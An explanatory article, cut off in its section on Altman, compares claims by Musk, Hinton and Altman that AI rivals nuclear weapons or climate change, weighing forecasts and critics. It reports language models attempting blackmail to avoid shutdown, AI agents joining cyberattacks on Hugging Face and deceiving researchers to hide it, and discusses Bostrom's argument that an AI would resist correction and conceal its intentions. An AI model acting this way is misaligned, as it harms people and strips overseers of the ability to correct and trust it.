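# How Musk, Hinton, Altman and Bengio compare AI to nuclear weapons and climate change

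## Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

Since 2014, some of the best-known people in artificial intelligence have compared its dangers with those of nuclear weapons and climate change. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, was among the first. Others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose research underlies today's AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

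Much of what worries them does not exist yet, including superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as driving or playing Go. They also fear two levels of harm. Extinction is the clearest case of an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but the survivors could rebuild. Researchers often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10% of humanity, which today means more than 800 million deaths.

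"More dangerous" can mean at least four things: that a danger has a worse worst case, is more likely, leaves people less time to act, or is harder to control. A danger can rank higher in one sense and lower in another. An asteroid ten kilometres wide could do more damage than any earthquake, but one strikes perhaps once in a hundred million years, while earthquakes kill people every year. Anyone who ranks AI above nuclear weapons therefore needs to say which sense they mean, and the speakers often do not.

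### Musk's statements and the argument behind them

On 3 August 2014, on Twitter, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet that day he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and called that possibility "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system, so Musk was picturing humanity as a brief first stage.

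In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, Pasick presented Musk's tweets alongside the argument from Bostrom that had alarmed him. Bostrom argued that intelligence does not guarantee good values. A machine could be brilliant at reaching its goals whatever they were, even though people associate wisdom with benevolence and humility. Bostrom thought it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

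Almost any goal makes the same few things useful. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can produce more of them with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire resources. It would produce none if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it also has a reason to resist correction, even without hating people or fearing death. A system that can improve its own design might quickly surpass human ability, and the people trying to correct it would then be the weaker side. Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's, compared the human position to that of ants on a building site, whose colony the builders destroy without any ill will.

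Unlike the AI in Bostrom's argument, a nuclear warhead has no goals and does not resist being dismantled. The argument therefore bears on how hard AI would be to control and how bad the worst outcome could be, but it does not yield a probability. It also assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues one goal, which seemed more natural in 2014 than it did later. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys the risks to humanity's survival, returned to the subject a few years later in *The Precipice Revisited*. He pointed out that language models are not inherently agents and have absorbed vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. He thought the difficulty had moved from teaching machines about ethics to making them care about it. But he expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, and the older worry applies to those agents.

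Musk kept repeating the warning. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he called AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat" and asked for international regulation (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). In August 2017, he wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea" (Segarra, 2017, *Elon Musk*).

Musk made the claim most fully on 11 March 2018, at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Austin, Texas, where he said, "Mark my words, AI is far more dangerous than nukes." Syrmopoulos reports in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’* that Musk called narrow AI "not a species-level risk". Musk said it would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons, but that only digital superintelligence threatened the species.

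Musk's evidence was the speed of progress, and he cited AlphaGo, a Google program that had beaten the world's best Go players. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), the festival's own account, adds that AlphaGo's successor reached a superhuman level after about 70 hours of play against itself. Both programs are narrow AI, the kind Musk exempted. They show how fast a machine can overtake people at one task, but they are weak evidence of whether a general system would do harm.

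Musk used the comparison to argue for regulating AI. He argued that nobody would let people build nuclear warheads as they pleased, and that AI was more dangerous than warheads. IBTimes India quotes him as asking, "So why do we have no regulatory oversight?" He wanted a public body with "insight and then oversight" to confirm that developers were working safely.

Musk's argument for regulating AI does not require AI to be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Governments license aircraft and medicines, which are far less dangerous than warheads, so a case for overseeing AI could stand even if AI were a tenth as dangerous as the bomb. The argument is weaker where it compares AI to warheads. An inspector can recognise a warhead, which has one use, but AI software has thousands of uses, and the version Musk feared did not exist in 2018, so no one could inspect it. Musk admitted that he did not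 know who should regulate AI, according to CIO Dive.

Elsewhere in the SXSW talk, Musk thought another world war, and with it a new Dark Ages, was likely at some point, and he proposed a colony on Mars from which civilisation could recover. He still considered AI far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, so he was probably not judging danger by likelihood alone. He more likely thought that humanity could recover from a nuclear war but might not recover from a superintelligence.

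In April 2023 Musk returned to the comparison on Twitter, writing, "AGI is significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons, in my opinion." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, which is less than superintelligence. But Musk may still have meant superintelligence, because his next sentence was about something "vastly smarter" than smart humans. *'AI is significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons'* (D'Cruze, 2023) quotes both sentences. In September 2026, while backing a call to slow AI development, Musk replied to his own 2014 tweet with "12 years ago" (Sputnik's Chinese service, 2026).

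### The critics

In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, dismissed the doomsday talk about AI as "pretty irresponsible". He said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied on Twitter, "His understanding of the subject is limited," but gave no argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* covered the exchange. Zuckerberg's examples were of narrow AI, and its benefits could be as large as he believed without making a superintelligence any safer.

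Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said on a podcast in February 2018 that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he took the threat seriously, and that he plainly did not worry about his cars deciding to mow people down. Musk objected that Pinker had confused a car's narrow AI with general AI, which would have far more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet a goal. A system with an open-ended one never reaches a point where it has done enough, which is why it keeps seeking resources in Bostrom's argument. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker*, sided with Musk, and was right on this point, because the good behaviour of a system that can only drive is poor evidence about a system that can plan. Pinker's remark still raises a fair challenge, since those who fear general AI have to argue from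 theory when existing machines do not show the behaviour they predict.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, objected on grounds of timing. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil machines with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On this view, a problem can be real but too distant to work on usefully. The strength of the objection depends on how distant the problem is and how long it takes to prepare. In 2017 Musk, who was not addressing Ng, told a meeting of US governors that people would not know how to react to AI until they saw robots killing people in the street. He wanted regulation before then.

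A more personal charge is that Musk has spent years building the technology he warns about. In 2014 he was an investor in the AI company Vicarious, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, and he co-founded OpenAI the following year and xAI in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI while telling a conference in Riyadh that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". His answer, as far as he has given one, is that careful builders make a bad outcome less likely. In 2016 he described OpenAI's mission as "minimizing the risk of existential harm", according to muskwiki, an online collection of his statements.

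Musk could be right about the danger of AI even if he is adding to it, so the charge does not make his comparison false. But it does make his answer harder to accept as a general policy. Allison Duettmann, a safety researcher who also spoke at SXSW in 2018, observed that once some players are developing advanced AI, every other player has an immediate incentive to do the same. Each of them can then justify joining in with the same reason Musk gave.

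Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected when US senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that the danger from AI was "probably greater" than that of nuclear war. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) replied that a nuclear war would, by standard estimates, kill hundreds of millions of people, and that those estimates are based on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, later weapons tests and a known stock of warheads. He called the figures for AI "mere speculation". He accepted that criminals would use AI for fraud and for attacks on poorly protected infrastructure. But even if misuse of AI caused another Covid-19, which killed between 19 and 36 million people if unexplained deaths are included, he argued that the death toll would still be a tenth of that of a nuclear war.

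Marcus is right about the evidence, and his point counts heavily against Musk's "by a lot", because nobody has data to support so confident a margin. But the nuclear toll he cites is the toll *if* a war happens, and there is also little evidence about how likely such a war is. Weak evidence also doesn't make a danger small, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

The main disagreement between Marcus and Bostrom is over whether people could shut down a dangerous AI. Marcus expects that if AI killed people on the scale of Covid, at least 85% of the planet would support closing data centres or even bombing them, and he assumes this would work. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently capable system would have foreseen the attempt and prepared for it. Which of them is right depends on how capable and independent AI systems become. Marcus notes in the same post that an OpenAI model, GPT-6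 Astra, seems to have been involved in cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and others. This is far from showing that a system could survive a worldwide effort to shut it down, but it does suggest that language models are no longer just tame systems that answer questions.

### Forecasts that cover both dangers

One way to test Musk's claim is to estimate both dangers on the same scale, as Ord did with his own estimates in *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, which makes the AI catastrophe a hundred times as likely. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If both were wrong in the direction least favourable to Musk, the chances would be about 3.3% for AI and 0.3% for nuclear war, and the AI catastrophe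 would still be about eleven times as likely.

AI's large lead over nuclear war in Ord's table depends a good deal on what he was counting. He rated nuclear war low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to extinction. His figure excludes a war that killed billions but left survivors able to recover, though he thought such disasters far more likely than extinction, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His definition also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which AI could plausibly cause. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, adds that Ord never says exactly which AI scenarios his 1 in 10 covers, so it may or may not include deliberate misuse. Ord said "Nuclear risk is up" in a later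 update, but he did not revise the table.

In a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events, mostly political and economic ones over short periods. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and then revised their forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, listed the AI forecasts alongside those for other risks.

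| Median forecast by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Superforecasters on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear experts on nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | about 1 in 15 |
| AI experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The last column divides the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe, which gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. That chance is about 2% for nuclear weapons and about 18% for AI.

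Their written arguments partly explain the gap. A nuclear war would fall mainly on the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody has a reason to aim missiles at Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. A war would kill the people there only if it caused a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. The forecasters disagreed widely about the models that predict one. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Sceptics made the same point about remote populations in the case of AI, but other participants replied that an AI might act to prevent its own shutdown, use up resources that people need, or alter the environment until humans could not live in it. The harm would then continue after the initial attack, as in Bostrom's argument.

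Neither way of counting is uniquely correct. Suppose we measure danger by expected deaths among people alive at the time, and suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills the same share of humanity, *s*, whichever technology causes it. On the superforecasters' medians, the expected toll is 3.926% × *s* + 0.074% of humanity for nuclear weapons and 1.75% × *s* + 0.38% for AI. AI is therefore the greater danger if *s* is below about 14%, and nuclear weapons are if it is above. Anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will consider AI more dangerous.

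The comparison also depends on the period. In 2022, the superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% and that of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. They also considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, and ranked AI higher only in their forecasts for 2050 and later.

The specialists' figures put AI above nuclear weapons on both outcomes, which seems to give Musk's claim more support. However, different people judged each technology, and specialists tend to give high estimates for the danger they study. The same pattern appeared in a later survey of nuclear risk alone, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, in which nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5% and superforecasters put it at 1%. Specialists may know more, or people who already fear a technology may be more likely to study it. Karger, Rosenberg and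 colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed neither side's views much.

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the thinking behind them has since proved wrong. In 2025 the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI actually made on four tests, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance. The results on these four tests support Musk's complaint at SXSW that the doubters had a weak "batting average".

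The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the short-run results don't establish that the experts were right about extinction. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters raised their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Anyone who shares their other judgements but now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely should therefore move towards 1%, which widens AI's lead over nuclear weapons as an extinction risk. The survey included no such question about catastrophe, where nuclear weapons ranked ahead of AI.

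The newest forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dates from May and June 2026 and uses the same 10% threshold. AI experts estimated the risks under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe fell to 2%, and AI's share of the total risk fell to roughly 30%.

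These experts thought that, if AI progresses rapidly, it will pose a greater risk of catastrophe than all other causes combined, including nuclear war. Musk has said something close to this since 2014, but the experts' view depends on rapid progress, and they work on AI. The survey had no separate question about nuclear war, and some respondents doubted that anyone could separate the two risks, because they expected AI to play a part in almost any future catastrophe. Musk gave his own example on 15 September 2026, when he warned of an AI that gained control of military systems and launched nuclear weapons. When someone at the event objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, he replied that they presumably still get software updates (Phoenix New Media, 2026).

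## Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI may be more urgent than climate change

Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to climate change, and he was more careful than Musk about what he was comparing. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent decades working on neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units and learn from examples. In 1986 he co-wrote a paper on back-propagation, a method developers still use to train AI systems. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

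Hinton compared AI with climate change on 5 May 2023, in an interview for Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*. "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change," he said, calling it "a huge risk too". He added, "But I think this might end up being more urgent." News had broken days earlier that he had resigned from Google, where he had worked since 2013 (Fortune, 2023). He left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words might affect the company.

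Other outlets soon made the claim stronger. Three days later, Daniel (2023) wrote in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that even the threat of climate change does not compare to AI. A photo caption in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) went further, saying Hinton had told Reuters that AI "had become a bigger threat to humans than climate change". Hinton had said that AI "might" be more urgent, not that it was a bigger threat.

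### Hinton's argument

Hinton thinks little time is left. In the week of the Reuters interview, he told the New York Times that he used to believe machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He told Reuters that the danger was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now".

He also thinks people might never recover from a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. As in Bostrom's argument, the danger comes from subgoals, the intermediate steps an AI works out toward its goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example Hinton gave in September 2026, of an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that people wanted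 less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But Hinton warned that even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Hinton's remaining premise is that the remedy for climate change is clearer than the remedy for AI. He told Reuters that for climate change "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

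Hinton held the two dangers to different standards here. AI also has a simple remedy in theory, which is to stop building more powerful systems. But in the same interview Hinton dismissed a pause in research as "utterly unrealistic", and he told CNN that if the United States stopped, China would not. If a remedy has to be politically achievable, climate change does not have an easy one either, because a country that stops burning carbon bears the cost while others carry on. In 2025, Inside Climate News' *‘Millions of Avoidable Deaths’* reported that the United States had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, and that researchers considered the opportunities for a fair transition to renewable energy "largely untapped".

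Engineers know how to make clean electricity, so a country can replace coal with wind and solar power without losing its supply. A country that stops developing AI, however, gives up whatever the next systems would have offered, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that reliably does what people want.

### Urgency and size

The urgency of a danger depends on how much time is left to prevent it and how long prevention takes. Suppose one crew has to repair two dams. Without repairs, the large dam will burst in 30 years and kill 10 million people, and the small dam will burst in five years and kill 1 million. The large dam takes ten years to repair and the small one takes five. If the crew starts with the small dam, it finishes both by year 15 and nobody dies. If it starts with the large dam, the small one bursts and 1 million people die. The crew should therefore repair the small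 dam first, even though it endangers fewer people.

If the large dam already leaks, and the leak kills 500,000 people a year until the repair is complete, the crew should start with the large dam instead. Starting with the small dam would save 1 million people, but it would delay the large repair by five years, and the leak would kill another 2.5 million in that time. Climate change is more like the leaking dam, because it does harm while people wait. So even if the deadline for AI is nearer, that alone isn't enough reason to deal with AI first.

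The example exaggerates the conflict, because different people can work on each problem. Few of the engineers who build wind farms could make AI safer, so the two causes compete mainly for public money and political attention. Hinton also did not ask anyone to take resources from climate work. On the day of the Reuters interview, he tweeted that developers should continue with AI but put "comparable resources" into making it safe.

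Not knowing the remedy can make a danger more urgent, because nobody knows how long the search will take. If superintelligence were 20 years away and making it safe took five years, people could wait 15 years to start. If making it safe might take 25 years, they could already be late. This reasoning fails if early work is useless, which was roughly Andrew Ng's objection to Musk. By 2023, however, researchers had capable language models to experiment on. The reasoning also fails if no remedy exists, since more time would not help.

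By September 2026 Hinton had a clearer idea of what governments should do. He wanted independent evaluators to test AI models, and he said senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks the safety of medicines in the United States. Such tests could keep a dangerous model off the market but would not show anyone how to build a safe one, so Hinton's 2023 remark still applies to the technical problem.

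### The harm from climate change

The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, estimates that heat kills 546,000 people a year and that the rate of these deaths has risen 23% since the 1990s. It also links a record 154,000 deaths in 2024 to wildfire smoke. *Climate change inaction being paid for in millions of lives every year* (2025), which announced these findings, adds that air pollution from fossil fuels causes 2.5 million deaths a year.

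Climate change does not cause all of these deaths. Heat killed people before the climate warmed, so warming accounts for only some of the 546,000 heat deaths. The 2.5 million die from air pollution, which would harm them even if carbon dioxide did not warm the planet. But Hinton's remedy, to stop burning carbon, would prevent most of those deaths too, which strengthens the case for acting on climate quickly.

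The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. This estimate covers only deaths from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress, not those from wars or economic collapse. In 2024 the average global temperature exceeded pre-industrial levels by more than 1.5°C for the first time, according to the University of Washington's *Warnings and Opportunities on Climate and Health*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, projected in 2023 that the policies in place at the end of 2020 would lead to about 3.2°C of warming by 2100.

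Scientists know less about the worst cases. In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had neglected high levels of warming and how famine, conflict and disease could reinforce one another. They wanted scientists to study whether climate change could cause a worldwide collapse of society or even human extinction. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear war.

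In October 2026 a Lancet commission on global threats to health placed 17 threats in two tiers. The upper tier holds nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, for example to make biological weapons, because the commission thought either could cause extinction this century. Climate change is in the lower tier, along with obesity, smoking and 12 others. The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Better policy could prevent the loss of more than 1 billion of these years from each lower-tier threat by 2100, and 1 billion is about twice the toll of Covid-19, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026).

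The commission's ranking supports Hinton's claim less than it appears to. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the ranking's AI figures to the 2022 forecasting tournament, so the ranking adds no new estimate of the danger. The ranking's AI category is malicious use, whereas Hinton also fears AI that causes harm nobody intended.

The two tiers also look closer when compared by expected harm. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4%, which in a population of 8 billion means 32 million expected deaths, or about 1.3 billion lost years at 40 years per death. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% gives nearly 10 billion lost years. The commission's figure for obesity is 23.1 billion. So AI belongs in the upper tier mainly for people who give extra weight to extinction.

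### Critics who point to present harm

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, criticised Hinton in a May 2023 interview with Fast Company. He had said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out, were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker objected that AI was already harming people, especially those with the least power, and that the harm could be existential for them. She considered the companies that control AI a more pressing problem than machines that might escape control.

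Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental cost of AI, made a related objection in her 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*. She called the focus on future existential risks a distraction from harms that people can measure and reduce now. Her examples included biased systems and AI's carbon emissions. Training BLOOM, a language model she had helped study, emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

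In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms. This is evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a minister who spends a year on one AI law may have no time for another.

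The point about emissions is harder to dismiss because AI has grown since Luccioni's talk. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. Many of those data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and 1.5% is a small share. But powering AI's growth with gas or coal worsens climate change, so the two dangers are connected. Anyone who shares both Hinton's and Luccioni's fears therefore has two reasons to want data centres built more slowly.

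### The dispute with Jensen Huang

In July 2025 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity from AI within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He disagreed with his fellow Turing Award winner LeCun, who is more optimistic, and pointed out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

By 2026 Hinton's usual estimate was 10% to 20%, but reporters differed over what it meant. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as the chance of societal collapse, a much smaller harm. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates were a "wild guess".

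The following month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Ezra Klein's podcast that Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He also called such predictions "hurtful" because they might scare young people away from college. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang had already told CBS there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030.

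Huang is right that no experiment or historical record yields a figure of 10%, as Hinton himself had said. But the same is true of 0%, which is a bolder claim because it leaves no room for error. The two figures also cover different periods, so someone could believe that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone by 2030 and still see a 10% chance of it over several decades.

Hinton was badly wrong in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. But he was right about neural networks, which he defended for decades while most of the field doubted them. In October, according to Constantin, Hinton said that a few years earlier people had thought it fanciful that AI agents would go rogue and communicate with one another, "and it's all happened". Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and Hinton said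 that they had deceived researchers to hide what they did. The episode supports his view that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes.

Huang suggested that those who warn of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", a remark that Hong (2026) used as a headline. Huang has an interest of his own, because a slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's sales. Hinton, by contrast, resigned from Google before he began his campaign, though neither man's motives establish how dangerous AI is.

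They disagree more about numbers than about policy. On the same podcast, Huang said that if AI companies really could not control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Someone would have to check whether a company was in control, and Hinton wants independent evaluators to do that.

Hinton defended his estimate by telling the Guardian that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that with AI "you don't get a second chance". The exact figure matters less than Huang implied, because most people would also refuse to board at 1%. However, a passenger who refuses usually loses only a little time, while forgoing AI could mean losing the great benefits Hinton himself expects, including new medical treatments. A seriously ill passenger on the way to hospital might accept a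 risk that a tourist would not. Individuals also can't opt out of the risks of AI as they can refuse to board a bus, because the decisions of companies and governments expose everyone to them.

Hinton does not conclude from his example that nobody should build advanced AI. In September he compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. By November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He told Kennedy that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

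### An AI Chernobyl

In November 2026 Hinton made a nuclear comparison himself, telling the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He meant an AI-powered attack on the energy supply that would bring down power grids or the financial system. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes him as saying that "we could recover from it" and that it would make world leaders "sit up and take notice". Such an attack would be a much smaller event than the extinction he warns of elsewhere.

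In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. A United Nations study later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people with the highest exposure.

An AI that escapes its makers' control is more like a nuclear reactor than a nuclear bomb. A bomb kills because someone decides to use it, and governments try to deter that decision. Nobody wanted the explosion at Chernobyl, which was caused by a flawed reactor design and by operators who broke rules and did not know about the flaw. The remedies for such accidents are better engineering and more openness about faults. A reactor is a poor match for Hinton's other case, in which criminals or hostile governments direct the AI, because then someone intends the harm.

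A reactor accident also differs from climate change because it happens at a known place and time, so voters and politicians can see what caused it and demand a response. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades from billions of ordinary activities, and people can't trace a disaster to any single day of emissions. Governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents quickly five months after Chernobyl, but they have been negotiating over climate change for more than 30 years.

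A visible accident can also provoke the wrong response. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, although they emitted almost no carbon. A frightening blackout could similarly lead governments to ban useful AI while neglecting the most dangerous systems.

Hinton's hope that an accident would wake people up depends on a recoverable accident happening before an unrecoverable one. Bostrom's argument gives a reason for doubt, since a sufficiently capable AI would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted while people could still stop them, and people found out about them. If today's systems keep failing in ways that people notice, governments will have warnings to act on. Hinton expects a large one by the end of 2027.

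## Sam Altman's use of the atomic bomb and nuclear inspection as models for AI

Sam Altman has compared OpenAI's work with the Manhattan Project, the US-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, to convey how ambitious that work is and the responsibility that comes with it. He has also proposed an international body to inspect AI developers, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

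Neither comparison ranks AI against other dangers, but Altman did so in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, some months before he co-founded OpenAI. He called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, but he doubted that they would kill everyone. He therefore ranked AI first for its worst case rather than its likelihood, and was clearer than Musk about the basis of his ranking. His reasoning was close to that of Bostrom, whose book he recommended.

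### The Manhattan Project

In 2019 Altman told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the Manhattan Project had been on the scale of OpenAI, "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, saying "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz published both remarks in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made Altman famous. The comparison was mostly about ambition, since OpenAI had roughly 100 employees in 2019 and the Manhattan Project had about 130,000 at its peak.

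By July 2025 Altman sounded less comfortable. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he gave the Manhattan Project as an example of scientists looking at their creation and asking, "What have we done?"

The remark about possibility matters more, because it implies that nobody could have prevented the bomb. History only partly supports this. Many of the scientists joined the project because they feared a German bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany was not building one, he left, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the project continued without its main justification. On the other hand, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so an American refusal would probably have delayed nuclear weapons rather than prevented them.

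### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman, Hinton and Bengio. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Musk did not sign it, although two months earlier he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

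The word "alongside" puts AI among the world's priorities but does not imply that the risks are equal. Someone who thought AI only a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction could have signed the statement in good conscience. The center's own headline in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was stronger: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War."

The sentence does not mention climate change. The omission is only weak evidence that the signatories considered climate change a smaller problem, because they included Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter. Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, signed too. The sentence also does not propose a remedy, which made it easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign it.

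### How nuclear inspection works

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI development above a certain level of capability, and he cited the IAEA as a precedent for international rules. He returned to the comparison six days later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA", with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, and would leave smaller companies and open-source developers alone. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before governments made it compulsory.

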